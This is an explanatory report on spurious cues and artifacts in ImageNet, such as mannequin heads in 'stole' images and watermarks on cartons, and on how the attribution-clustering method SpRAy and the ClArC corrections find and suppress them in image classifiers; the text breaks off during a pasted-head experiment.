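# Spurious Cues in ImageNet: Mannequin Heads, Watermarks and Other Artifacts, and Their Effect on Trained Models

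## How ImageNet was built and how a classifier learns more than the object

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into named classes. Computer vision researchers use it to train and compare image classifiers, which are programs that take a photograph and return the name of a class, such as "tench" or "hummingbird". The photographs in a class often share more than the named object. Some stoles (a kind of shawl) are shown on shop mannequins, some photographs of cartons have Chinese watermarks, and some hummingbirds hover at feeders. A classifier trained on such photographs can learn to treat the mannequin, the watermark or the feeder as evidence for the class. It then classifies ImageNet photographs correctly by relying on a cue that may mislead it on other photographs.

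In this report, a *cue* is anything in an image that a classifier can use as evidence for a class, whether or not it is part of the object. A *core feature* is a cue that is part of the object, such as a hummingbird's beak. An *artifact* is a cue that is in a class's images because of how people made or collected them.

ImageNet dates from 2009, but by the name nearly everyone means the version used in the 2012 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), an annual competition. The competition's page, ImageNet (2012), gives 16 June 2012 as the release date of the training and validation images. The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), lists 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. Another 50,000 validation images, 50 per class, are used to measure a classifier after training. Each image has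 exactly one label.

ImageNet is old but still in use. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) calls accuracy on its validation images the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition, and notes that most researchers still compute it from the original 2012 labels.

### Search first, check afterwards

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the images got their labels. For each class, ImageNet's creators took an entry from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. They entered the synonyms into several search engines, both alone and with the parent term added ("whippet dog" for "whippet"). To find more images, they also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for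 small paid tasks, then viewed the results in grids, along with the definition of one class and a link to Wikipedia, and picked every image that contained the object. An image entered the dataset if a large enough majority picked it.

The search query fixed the label before anyone looked at the picture. Workers could reject the label but could not propose a better one, and they had explicit instructions to ignore clutter. A photograph of a stole on a mannequin correctly passes this check because it contains a stole, and a photograph of a carton with a watermark across it passes because it contains a carton. No step compared a picture with the others in its class, so workers had no occasion to notice that many of them shared a watermark.

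A web search for a word that names merchandise tends to return sellers' photographs, which reflect how sellers display their goods. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) mentions domain names and timestamps in the corner of many "carton" images, along with the watermarks. The domain names and timestamps would fit images that came from sellers. The watermarks could plausibly have come from the Chinese-language queries, but this is a guess based on the collection procedure, not on tracing the images.

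The way people pose for photographs can also give a classifier cues beyond the object. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of the image and ignores how they are arranged, which makes it possible to see which patches counted most for each class. For "tench", a large freshwater fish, these were often fingers against a greenish background. Anglers hold the fish up for the picture, so their fingers appear in the photographs about as reliably as the fish does.

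Objects from other ImageNet classes can also serve as cues. Tsipras and colleagues had people re-examine 10,000 validation images and found that 2,156 contained objects from more than one class. For 650 of these, most annotators thought the main object was not the one the label named. Classifiers still predicted the label far more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. For example, a "pickelhaube", the spiked German helmet, tends to appear above a more prominent "military uniform". Uniforms are common in images labelled "pickelhaube", but few images labelled "military uniform" show the helmet, and a classifier can score well by exploiting that asymmetry. The number of images found to contain several classes depends on how thoroughly they are checked. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, estimated 15 to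 21% of the validation set, while Volkov and colleagues found 33.3% in their full re-annotation of 2026. They also judged about 12% of the original labels wrong.

The workers' check may have made the classes more uniform. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt a version of ImageNet from LAION, a huge set of captioned web images, selecting images by caption alone. Their copy has 822,000 images in 915 of the classes. In almost two-thirds of those classes, the caption-selected images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's, and classifiers trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on them. CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images and not on ImageNet's labels, did about equally well on both sets (within 2%), so the new images were not simply harder. Shirali and Hardt attribute the difference to how the images were selected.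 A person who sees the whole picture can favour typical-looking images, along with whatever else tends to appear in them. A caption carries much less of that information. The drop in accuracy reflects every difference between the two collections, so it does not measure the effect of spurious cues in particular.

### From picture to class

Before classification, software scales the photograph and cuts out a square called the crop, commonly 224 by 224 pixels. Anything outside the crop has no effect on the answer. A neural network then turns the pixels, layer by layer, into a list of numbers. The numbers just before the final layer are the *penultimate-layer features*. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 of them. Training determines what each feature responds to, which may be something other than an object, such as fur or lettering.

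The final layer gives every class a score, its *logit*. For an image $x$ with features $\phi_1(x), \dots, \phi_D(x)$, the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

where the weights $w_{kj}$ and the constant $b_k$ also come from training. It is a plain weighted sum. If feature 700 responds to lettering and its weight for "carton" is positive, lettering raises the score for "carton", whatever else is in the picture. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that adding 1 to one class's logit multiplies its odds against any other class by $e$, about 2.7.

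The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of images for which that answer matches the label. Each image has only one label, so the answer "military uniform" counts as wrong for an image labelled "pickelhaube", even if the person wearing the helmet is in full dress uniform.

Most people who need such a network for a new task take one already trained on ImageNet and train it further, which is called *fine-tuning*. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) describes a common variant that takes little compute, in which every layer except the last is frozen and new weights are fitted to the old features. If the original network has a feature that responds to lettering, the new one keeps it and can use it.

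### When a cue is spurious, and when it does harm

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) defines its terms using sets. Let $C_k$ be the set of all possible images, not just training images, that contain an object of class $k$, and let $S$ be the set of all possible images that contain some cue $s$. The cue is a *correlated feature* of the class if it often occurs with the object but also occurs without it. Formally, neither $C_k \cap S$ nor $S \setminus C_k$ is empty. One image in each of these two sets would satisfy the formal condition, so the definition depends largely on the word "often".

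A correlated feature is a *spurious feature* when the classifier uses it as evidence for the class. This depends on the classifier, so the same watermark can be spurious for one network and have no effect on another. A spurious feature is *harmful* when it is enough by itself to make the classifier predict class $k$ for an image without the object.

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two ways a spurious cue can cause errors. In a "spurious class extension", the classifier answers $k$ on images that contain the cue but no object of class $k$, as when it answers "hummingbird" for an empty bird feeder. This may not lower test accuracy, because the test set may contain no empty feeders. In a "spurious shared feature", the cue appears with two classes, $k$ and $l$, but more often in the training images of $k$, and the classifier answers $k$ for images of $l$. Their example is the water jet, which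 appears with both "fireboat" and "fountain". The same cue can cause both kinds of error.

The sets alone do not separate spurious features from core ones. Wheels occur both with and without sports cars, so they satisfy the definition of a correlated feature, but a classifier can reasonably use them to recognize a sports car. To call a feature spurious, someone must also judge that it is not part of the object. Not every spurious feature is a defect. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that people use context too. Someone who sees a small blur beside a bird feeder will reasonably guess that it is a bird.

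Whether a cue is spurious often depends on the classifier's purpose. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds. The water in the background is spurious if the aim is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but relevant if the aim is to classify them by habitat, in which case the bird's appearance is spurious. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds are on water more often) from those that sampling creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Watermarks on cartons look like a product of sampling. Military uniforms under spiked helmets mostly reflect a real correlation, and a larger or more careful collection would not remove it.

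A model that gives right answers by relying on spurious features is called a *Clever Hans predictor*. The term comes from Hans, a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, until a 1907 investigation showed that he was reading his examiner's body language.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the artifacts that classifiers learn to rely on from *backdoors*, which are planted deliberately. To create a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a grey pixel at a fixed position, to training images from many classes and changes all their labels to one target class. The trigger is the only feature in those images that indicates the target class, so the network has to learn it strongly enough to override everything else. Artifacts occur naturally in images that are usually labeled correctly and nearly always contain the object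 as well, so they influence the classifier less. They are also harder to find, because the affected images don't stand out from the rest of their class and whether an artifact counts as a fault depends on what an expert expects the model to use.

### Why training rewards a cue

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset has 1,000 classes with 1,300 training images each. A certain cue appears in 260 images of one class and in 260 images from all the other classes combined. An image drawn at random has a 1/1,000 probability of belonging to the class. If the image shows the cue, the probability is 260/(260 + 260), or 1/2. The cue thus raises the odds from 1:999 to 1:1, a factor of 999, even though four-fifths of the class's images lack it and half of the images that show it belong to other classes.

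Training lowers a quantity called the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A classifier that ignores the image and gives every class a probability of 1/1,000 has a loss of 6.91 per image. A classifier that responds only to the cue might give the class a probability of 1/2 whenever the cue appears and split the other half evenly among the remaining 999 classes. Its loss would be 0.69 on each of the 260 images of the class and 7.60 on each of the other 260. The average over all 520 would fall from 6.91 to about 4.15, so training will push the classifier toward using the cue. This classifier would also have a harmful spurious feature in the sense defined above, since 1/2 is far higher than the probability it gives to any other class when the cue appears.

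A real classifier also sees the object. The cue adds almost nothing when the object is large and clear, but it can decide the prediction when the object is small, half hidden or easily confused with something else. If the object leaves the classifier evenly split between this class and one rival, and the cue is independent of how the object looks, the same factor of 999 raises the probability of this class from 50% to 99.9%. The 2024 survey reports that networks tend to rely on the cue when it is easier to learn than the object or less noisy. A watermark, for example, varies much less from picture to picture than a terrier does.

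A classifier that already gets every training image right can still make use of a cue, as Anders and colleagues show in a small illustration. They take two classes of points in a plane, A and B, which differ only in their height. They fit a logistic regression, which computes the probability of one class as $\sigma(w^{T}x + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. The decision boundary, the line on which the two classes are equally probable, is horizontal and separates the points perfectly. Then they give some of the points in A an artifact by moving them far to the right, without changing their height. The horizontal line still separates the classes without error, but the line tilts when they train on these points.

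The line tilts because the loss of a correctly classified point is small but never zero. The points far to the right all belong to A, so any weight on the horizontal coordinate that favours A makes the model more confident about them and lowers the loss a little further. Training accuracy is 100% with either line, so it does not reveal the change. But a point of class B that lies far enough to the right can now fall on A's side, even though its height is typical of B. A straight line in two dimensions is much simpler than a deep network, so the example shows how the effect can arise but not how large it is in ImageNet.

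ImageNet's validation images do not reliably expose the problem either. The makers searched for and checked them in the same way as the training images, so a cue that is common in training is likely to be common in validation too, where relying on it raises accuracy. The two sets do differ somewhat, because the makers collected the validation images up to three years later. Kisel and colleagues found that the training class "canoe" consists mainly of canoes while its validation images show only kayaks, and that 34 of the 50 validation images of "planetarium" show one building in Buenos Aires. But nobody designed these mismatches to separate an object from the things that usually appear with it.

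More training data of the same kind would not show which cue is wrong. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) restates a 2022 result that two different causal structures can produce exactly the same training data but differ in which feature will still predict the label elsewhere. A person has to supply the knowledge that a stole is a garment and a mannequin is not, by inspecting either the images or what the network learns from them.

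## How the mannequin heads in the class "stole" were found

In *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* (2019), Anders, Marinč and colleagues computed how much each pixel contributed to a trained network's score for the correct class. A program then grouped the images by these contributions, and they inspected the groups that stood out. Looking at all 1.3 million ImageNet training images for two seconds each would take one person about 700 hours, and would not show which of the recurring objects a classifier uses. The researchers revised the paper in 2020 as *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, and a journal published it in 2022.

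The network was VGG-16, a 2014 design with 16 layers of weights. The 2020 version describes a group of "stole" images that show the garment on shop mannequins. The program found this group without being told to look for mannequins. In these images the mannequin's head contributed strongly to the score for "stole", although the head is not part of the garment. The group itself is only a set of similar pictures with a bright patch on each of their maps, and it took separate experiments to measure how much the head changes the network's output.

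Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced the method, *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They worked with PASCAL VOC 2007, an older collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One of their classifiers, an older, non-neural design, recognized horses very well. SpRAy sorted the horse images into four groups. In one group the evidence came from the horse and its rider, and in another from hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures, it came from a source tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures have such a tag. When the researchers pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". According to Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the organisers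 and participants of the PASCAL competition had overlooked the tags for years.

### A map of the evidence in each image

An *attribution map* shows how much each region of an image contributed to a class's score. Anders and colleagues made theirs with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which distributes the score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share.

A network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up contributions from the layer before it and passes the sum through a fixed function. Let $z_{ij}$ be the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, usually the output of $i$ times the weight of the connection. If neuron $j$ already has the relevance $R_j$, then neuron $i$ in the layer below gets

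$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Each neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons in the layer below in proportion to their contributions to it. The fractions for each neuron $j$ add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixels' shares add up to the original score.

Nobody uses the rule in quite this form, because it produces very large shares when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has relevance 6. If it received contributions of 4 and 2, it passes down 4 and 2. If it received 4 and −3.9, it passes down 240 and −234. The total is still 6, but a few neurons like this would dominate the map. For the middle layers, Anders and colleagues therefore used a variant called LRP-γ, which multiplies all positive weights by $1+\gamma$ before computing the shares. With $\gamma = 1$, the contributions count as 8 and −3.9, and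 the shares are about 11.7 and −5.7. Near the output, they used another variant, which adds a small constant to the denominator. An attribution map therefore depends on the researcher's choice of rule as well as on the network and the image.

They computed a map for every training image using the score of the labelled class, even when the network predicted a different class. In the 2019 version, they then summed the map's values across the three colour channels at each pixel, leaving 224 × 224 numbers per image. Positive numbers mark evidence for the label, and negative numbers evidence against it.

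### From maps to groups of images

SpRAy handles one class at a time, so it compares the roughly 1,300 maps for "stole" only with each other. It measures the pixel-by-pixel distance between every pair of maps and links each map to its ten nearest neighbours. (Ten is the number used in the 2019 version, where smaller values split the classes into too many fragments and larger ones made little difference.) The links form a matrix $A$, whose entry $a_{ij}$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are each among the other's ten nearest, 0.5 if only one is among the other's ten nearest, and 0 otherwise.

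Clustering the maps directly would be difficult, because each has more than 50,000 numbers. SpRAy first uses the links to give each image a much shorter description. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $d_i = \sum_j a_{ij}$, the total weight of the links at image $i$. The *graph Laplacian* is $L = D - A$, and SpRAy works with a rescaled form of it:

$$L_{\text{sym}} = D^{-1/2}\,(D - A)\,D^{-1/2}$$

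The unscaled version makes it easier to see what this matrix is good for. Give every image $i$ some number $v_i$. Then

$$v^{T} L\, v = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

which is small when linked images have similar numbers. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues are the assignments that come closest to this. If the images fall into two groups with no links between them, every image in one group can have one number and every image in the other group a different number at no cost, so two eigenvalues are exactly zero. Real classes rarely split that cleanly, but a group with only a few links to the rest still produces a very small eigenvalue. The 2019 version keeps 32 eigenvectors, so each image ends up with 32 coordinates, its *spectral embedding*. Images from one tightly linked group lie close together in these coordinates.

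The standard k-means algorithm then divides the embedded images into clusters. It places $k$ centres among the points, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned images, and repeats the last two steps. Nobody knows the right $k$ in advance, so Anders and colleagues ran the algorithm with every value from 2 to 30.

A program called UMAP reduces the 32 coordinates to two for plotting, while keeping neighbours near each other. Each class becomes a scatter of dots, and a person can pick out a clump and look at its images and maps side by side. In the plot for "garbage truck", one clump lies far from the rest, and all its images have the same watermark. The mannequin clump in "stole" is less separate, probably because pixel-by-pixel distance compares the same position in two maps. The watermark stays in its corner, but mannequin heads appear at different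 heights and sizes. The 2019 version also tested the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances between points within each map and so ignores where a shape sits and how it is turned.

*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) presents three open-source programs for this kind of search and reports that the ImageNet analysis used them. Zennit computes the maps, CoRelAy runs the clustering and ViRelAy displays the result.

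### Which of the thousand classes to look at

Lapuschkin and colleagues could go through 20 classes by hand. For ImageNet's 1,000, Anders and colleagues added a score, $\tau$, that ranks the classes by how sharply their clusters separate. It relies on Fisher discriminant analysis, an old statistical technique for finding the direction along which groups of points lie farthest apart relative to their own width. Take a clustering $C$ with clusters $c_1, \dots, c_K$. Let $\mu_k$ be the mean of cluster $c_k$ in the spectral embedding and $\mu$ the mean of all images, and define

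$$S^{(w)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{x \in c_k}(x-\mu_k)(x-\mu_k)^{T}, \qquad S^{(b)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^{T}$$

$S^{(w)}$ describes the scatter of images around their own cluster's mean, and $S^{(b)}$ describes the scatter of the cluster means. In the 2019 version, which uses only the single best direction, the separability of the clustering is

$$R(C) = \max_v \frac{v^{T} S^{(b)} v}{v^{T} S^{(w)} v}$$

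and $\tau$ is the average of $R(C)$ over the set $\mathbb{K}$ of all clusterings tried for the class:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

$S^{(b)}$ counts every cluster once, whatever its size, so a few dozen odd images among 1,300 can raise the score. This is useful if an artifact affects only a small part of a class.

To check whether $\tau$ indicates artifacts, Anders and colleagues inspected 103 classes by hand and recorded whether each contained images with a candidate artifact. The classes fell into three sets: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 drawn at random. Within each set, they computed the AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn class with an artifact has a higher $\tau$ than a randomly drawn class without one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUC was high among the top 20 and close to chance in the other two sets,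 where artifacts appeared only sporadically, though some appeared even among the 20 lowest-scoring classes.

A high $\tau$ is thus a good reason to inspect a class, though classes with a low $\tau$ may also contain artifacts. The evidence for the first claim is fairly weak because it covers only twenty classes, and the people who judged them had also designed the score. An AUC within the top 20 also measures only how well $\tau$ orders those classes, not how much more common artifacts are in them than in the rest of ImageNet.

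Planted cues allow a stricter test because the experimenters know which cue is in the data. Anders and colleagues made ten versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In each version they coloured 20% of the images of one digit, left everything else white, and trained a small network. They then coloured the whole validation set and measured accuracy to see whether the network had learned the colour. For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy fell below 30% and $\tau$ was correctly high. Results for the other digits were less consistent. The network trained on coloured 8s often mistook coloured digits for an 8, but $\tau$ was close to zero. For the digit 1, $\tau$ was high although the colour caused comparatively little confusion. So even with one simple cue per class, the method missed one case and nearly gave a false alarm in another.

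A search without attribution maps did worse in a different experiment. Anders and colleagues added a grey patch of 3 × 3 pixels to a quarter of the "airplane" images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then looked for outliers in the network's internal activations, using other researchers' method for detecting backdoors. The method detected a planted backdoor perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, but its AUC for the grey patch was barely above 0.5. The network classified only about half of the clean validation images correctly, and the experiment did not include SpRAy, so it doesn't show that attribution maps would have found the patch. It does support the claim that artifacts are harder to find than backdoors.

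### The other artifacts

Most of the other artifacts found are marks that occupy the same pixels in every affected image. The watermark on the garbage truck images is in the bottom left corner. Some "mountain bike" images have a distinctive grey border and a watermark. "Laptop" got the highest $\tau$ of all classes because of a series of digitally rendered laptop lids, all shown from the same angle on a white background and differing only in their printed pattern. In "jigsaw puzzle", the same cutting pattern covers otherwise ordinary pictures, such as one of a panda. The search also led to the Chinese watermark on cartons and to a small Alibaba watermark at the bottom right of images in many classes.

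Besides the mannequin heads, some images in the class "stole" have another artifact, rounded corners. These images all show the same person in the same blue stole, so one cannot separate the effect of the corners from that of the garment by looking at examples alone. Anders and colleagues call this artifact ill defined.

Two other finds, a coloured pattern in "ocarina" (a small wind instrument) and bare male upper bodies in "swimming trunks", look different from image to image.

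Anders and colleagues treat all of these as Clever Hans artifacts, but that description is debatable for the swimming trunks and the jigsaw puzzles, and clustering cannot settle either case. Men usually wear swimming trunks without a shirt, so the bare upper body reflects how people dress and would appear in almost any collection of such photographs. In the terms of this report, it is a spurious feature if the network uses it, but hardly an artifact. The jigsaw pattern is even harder to classify. It repeats exactly because of where the pictures came from, but the cuts are also what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle, and Anders and colleagues concede that in many of the images nothing else identifies the class.

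### Why some artifacts separate deeper in the network

The 2020 version also applies SpRAy inside the network, by stopping the relevance calculation at an intermediate layer and clustering the relevance of that layer's neurons instead of the pixels. Anders and colleagues compared $\tau$ at several depths for three classes, with layer 0 as the input and layer 10 as the deepest. $\tau$ was highest at the input for "laptop" and "mountain bike", and at layer 4 for "swimming trunks".

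This is consistent with neurons deeper in the network responding to a shape more or less regardless of where it is. A grey border covers the same pixels in every image that has one, so the pixel maps of those images nearly coincide. Upper bodies vary in size, posture and position, so two maps that both highlight one may share hardly any bright pixels. At layer 4, images of different torsos can still produce similar relevance because the neurons tolerate changes in position. That tolerance makes the border and the laptop lid harder to find at this layer, since they stand out because of their exact position.

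Three classes are limited evidence for a general rule, but a second observation also supports it. Anders and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the activations at layers 4 and 10 to detect each artifact, and made attribution maps for those classifiers too. For the mannequins, the layer 4 classifier responded to both the head and the stole, while the layer 10 classifier responded almost only to the head. For the laptops, the layer 4 classifier picked up the whole outline of the lid, and the layer 10 classifier picked up only its corners. A search only at the pixel level will tend to find watermarks and borders, and may miss objects such as mannequins.

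$\tau$ can also mislead, as it does for the class "swimming trunks". To see which images drive a class's score, Anders and colleagues removed one cluster at a time and recalculated the score. The two clusters whose removal lowered it most consisted of fairly similar but valid pictures of swimming trunks. The cluster of upper bodies ranked third out of 32, so an investigator who looked only at the top cluster would have found no artifact in the class.

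Harmless clusters can score highly because near-identical pictures produce near-identical maps, whatever the network uses as evidence. Repetition of any kind can therefore raise $\tau$, and ImageNet contains plenty of it. This probably explains part of the laptop lids' record score.

### Whether attribution maps can reveal an unknown cue

As Samek and Müller suggest, the map of a single test image can, in the extreme case, expose a classifier's reliance on a copyright tag. But Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a case in which looking at maps was not enough. They had inspected a deep network's maps for all 20 PASCAL classes by eye and noticed nothing wrong with "aeroplane". SpRAy then split the aeroplane images into distinct groups. In one group, much of the evidence came from the edges of the picture, where the software had added padding to make it square. For aeroplanes this padding was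 mostly plain blue, and changing how the software filled it strongly affected the network's output.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal spurious cues by planting the cues themselves. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and the cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Adding the cue to an image changed the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time in "spurious" networks and less than 10% of the time in "normal" ones.

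The researchers then compared attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights only the cue, using a similarity measure that scores identical images as 1. For images with the hospital tag, maps from the spurious networks scored between 0.47 and 0.88, depending on the method and the dataset. Maps from the normal networks, which did not rely on the tag, scored between 0.41 and 0.81. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. None of the mapping methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

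Adebayo and colleagues also asked whether maps of images without the tag would reveal that a network had learned it. They concluded that the maps would not, though their figures are less decisive. For three of the four mapping methods, the similarity between the two networks' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, roughly weak by the paper's rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But someone checking one network has no second network to compare it with, and would not know which differences mattered.

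In a user study, two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw attribution maps, some saw one of two other kinds of explanation and some saw only the predictions. Among participants who had not been warned of a possible cue, the median rating for a network that relied on a spurious cue was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. Among participants who knew about the cue, the median with attribution maps was still 3. It fell to 2 only in the group whose explanations gave a score for each of several named concepts, including the cue.

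None of these experiments used LRP or clustered maps, so they do not test SpRAy directly. The objection about unknown cues applies to SpRAy only in part. Adebayo and colleagues worry about a user who never looks at an image with the cue, but SpRAy covers every training image of a class, including the ones with mannequins, and places similar ones side by side. A viewer who might overlook one mannequin will notice a row of them. The aeroplanes are the best evidence that this helps, because the same researchers first looked at individual maps there and failed to find the cue.

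SpRAy can also raise false alarms, since a cluster of maps inherits the errors of the individual maps. The garbage trucks may be an example. Their watermark gave a clearly isolated cluster and high attribution, but when Anders and colleagues pasted it onto every validation image, accuracy hardly changed, which they found somewhat surprising. SpRAy is also weak on cues without a location, such as a blurred background or a colour cast, because a map shows where the evidence is and these cues are everywhere. Anders and colleagues kept the colour channels of their maps separate in the MNIST experiment because the cue was a colour, but they added the channels together in the 2019 analysis of ImageNet.

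*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic reading of attribution maps. It proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation detect unknown cues, and its subtitle replies to Adebayo and colleagues that some of them "may be effective". *SpurLens* (2025) avoids the dispute by starting from guesses instead of maps. It has the language model GPT-4 propose 32 possible cues for each of 100 ImageNet classes, then tests them on models that process both images and text. This method can find only cues that GPT-4 suggests. Apparently no one has published a repeat of the SpRAy search of ImageNet on a network newer than VGG-16.

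Clustering many maps is therefore best at finding suspected artifacts. It directs a person to a class, groups related images and marks the region they share. It also supplies the lists of images with and without a cue that later experiments need. It can't show that a class is free of artifacts, and it doesn't measure how much a cue affects the network's predictions.

The method also does not show how common a cue is. Anders and colleagues do not report what share of the "stole" images show a mannequin, and no one else seems to have published a count. The size of the cluster would not give that share, because an image can easily end up in a different cluster if the mannequin's head contributed little to the score or sits in an unusual part of the frame.

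## How strongly the mannequin head affects the classifier

The evidence on the mannequin head is mixed. In the 2020 version of their paper, Anders and colleagues pasted a head into photographs of other classes, and VGG-16's accuracy hardly changed. They also shifted the network's internal activations in a direction meant to represent the head, which raised the average score for "stole" above the average score for the correct class. The second result is less certain to involve mannequins, though the effect looks much larger.

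### A direction for the cue

The direction is a *concept activation vector* (CAV). Computing one means training a linear classifier on the activations of one layer of the network, which form a list of numbers, $x$, for each image. The classifier learns to distinguish images that contain the cue from images that do not. For the mannequin head, all the images come from the class "stole", and the two groups come from the clusters described in the previous section.

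Anders and colleagues used a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for a flat boundary with as much room as possible on either side. In its standard form, it chooses weights $v$ and a constant $\beta$ that minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v^{T}v + \eta \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - t_i\,(v^{T}x_i + \beta)\bigr)$$

where $t_i$ is +1 for an image with a mannequin and −1 for an image without one. The sum penalizes images that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term keeps the weights small, and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two. The weight vector $v$, scaled to length 1, is the CAV. The number $v^{T}x$ then gives the position of an image along the direction that separates mannequins from no mannequins.

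Such a direction is easy to find, so finding one proves little. The input to VGG-16 has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and the class has about 1,300 images. With so many more numbers than images, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of images, even randomly chosen ones. Telling whether the direction has to do with mannequins requires other evidence, such as the linear classifiers' attribution maps from the previous section.

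The vector also depends on correct lists of which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several correction methods with true labels for the cue and again with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis. They found the automatic labels unreliable when the cue was complex or when very few images broke the usual link between cue and class. They did not test mannequins, but a mannequin head is a fairly complex cue.

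### Two ways to correct the network

Anders and colleagues propose two corrections, called *Class Artifact Compensation* (ClArC). The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the cue to training images of all classes and then fine-tunes the network. If mannequin heads are as common in images of dogs and teapots as in images of stoles, they no longer help predict the class, so training does not reward the network for using them.

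In the earlier example with two classes of points, some points of class A had moved far to the right, which tilted the boundary. When Anders and colleagues shift some points of class B to the right by the same average distance and continue training, the boundary becomes almost horizontal again. A-ClArC worked very well on the coloured digits, where they knew the cue exactly. Some of the original networks got only about 10% of the digits right when every digit had the misleading colour. After fine-tuning, all the networks performed about as well on these digits as on the normal test set, where accuracy was about 99%.

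There are two ways to add the cue to photographs. One is to cut its pixels out of an affected image and paste them into others. The other is to use the concept activation vector (CAV) to add the cue to a layer's activations. With this second method, the layers up to that point stay frozen during fine-tuning, because otherwise the CAV could no longer represent the cue as the network changed.

The projective version, P-ClArC, needs no training apart from fitting the vector. It replaces the activations $x$ by

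$$h(x) = (I - vv^{T})\,x + vv^{T}z$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the mean activation of the images without the cue. The first term deletes whatever part of $x$ lies along $v$, and the second puts in the amount that is normal for an image without a mannequin.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, with $v = (1, 0)$, $x = (5, 2)$ and $z = (1, 3)$. The first term keeps only the second coordinate of $x$ and gives (0, 2). The second term keeps only the first coordinate of $z$ and gives (1, 0). Their sum is (1, 2), so the value along the cue's direction has gone from 5 to the normal value of 1, and the other value is still 2.

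If the next step is a weighted sum $w^{T}x + b$, the same correction can be made by changing $w$ and $b$. With $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = 0$, the original score is 12 and the corrected score is 4. Changing the weights to $(0, 1)$ and the constant to 2 also gives 4, and the first activation no longer affects the score.

P-ClArC assumes that everything else the network represents lies at right angles to $v$, which Anders and colleagues openly state is a strong assumption. Suppose that the folds of a stole also raise the first activation, so that a photograph of a stole without any mannequin gives (4, 2). P-ClArC turns this into (1, 2) as well, removing the evidence from the folds. Even when the assumption holds, the network does not learn to use other features instead. Anders and colleagues therefore describe P-ClArC as suppression rather than unlearning, and do not expect it to make the network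 generalize better.

### Pasting the head into photographs

Anders and colleagues tested the pasted head on VGG-16 with its published ImageNet weights, using 100 of the 1,000 classes. They fine-tuned one copy with A-ClArC for ten passes through the training images and, for comparison, another with the same settings on unchanged images. They then measured accuracy on the ordinary validation images and on a *poisoned validation set*, here the same images with the head pasted into each one.

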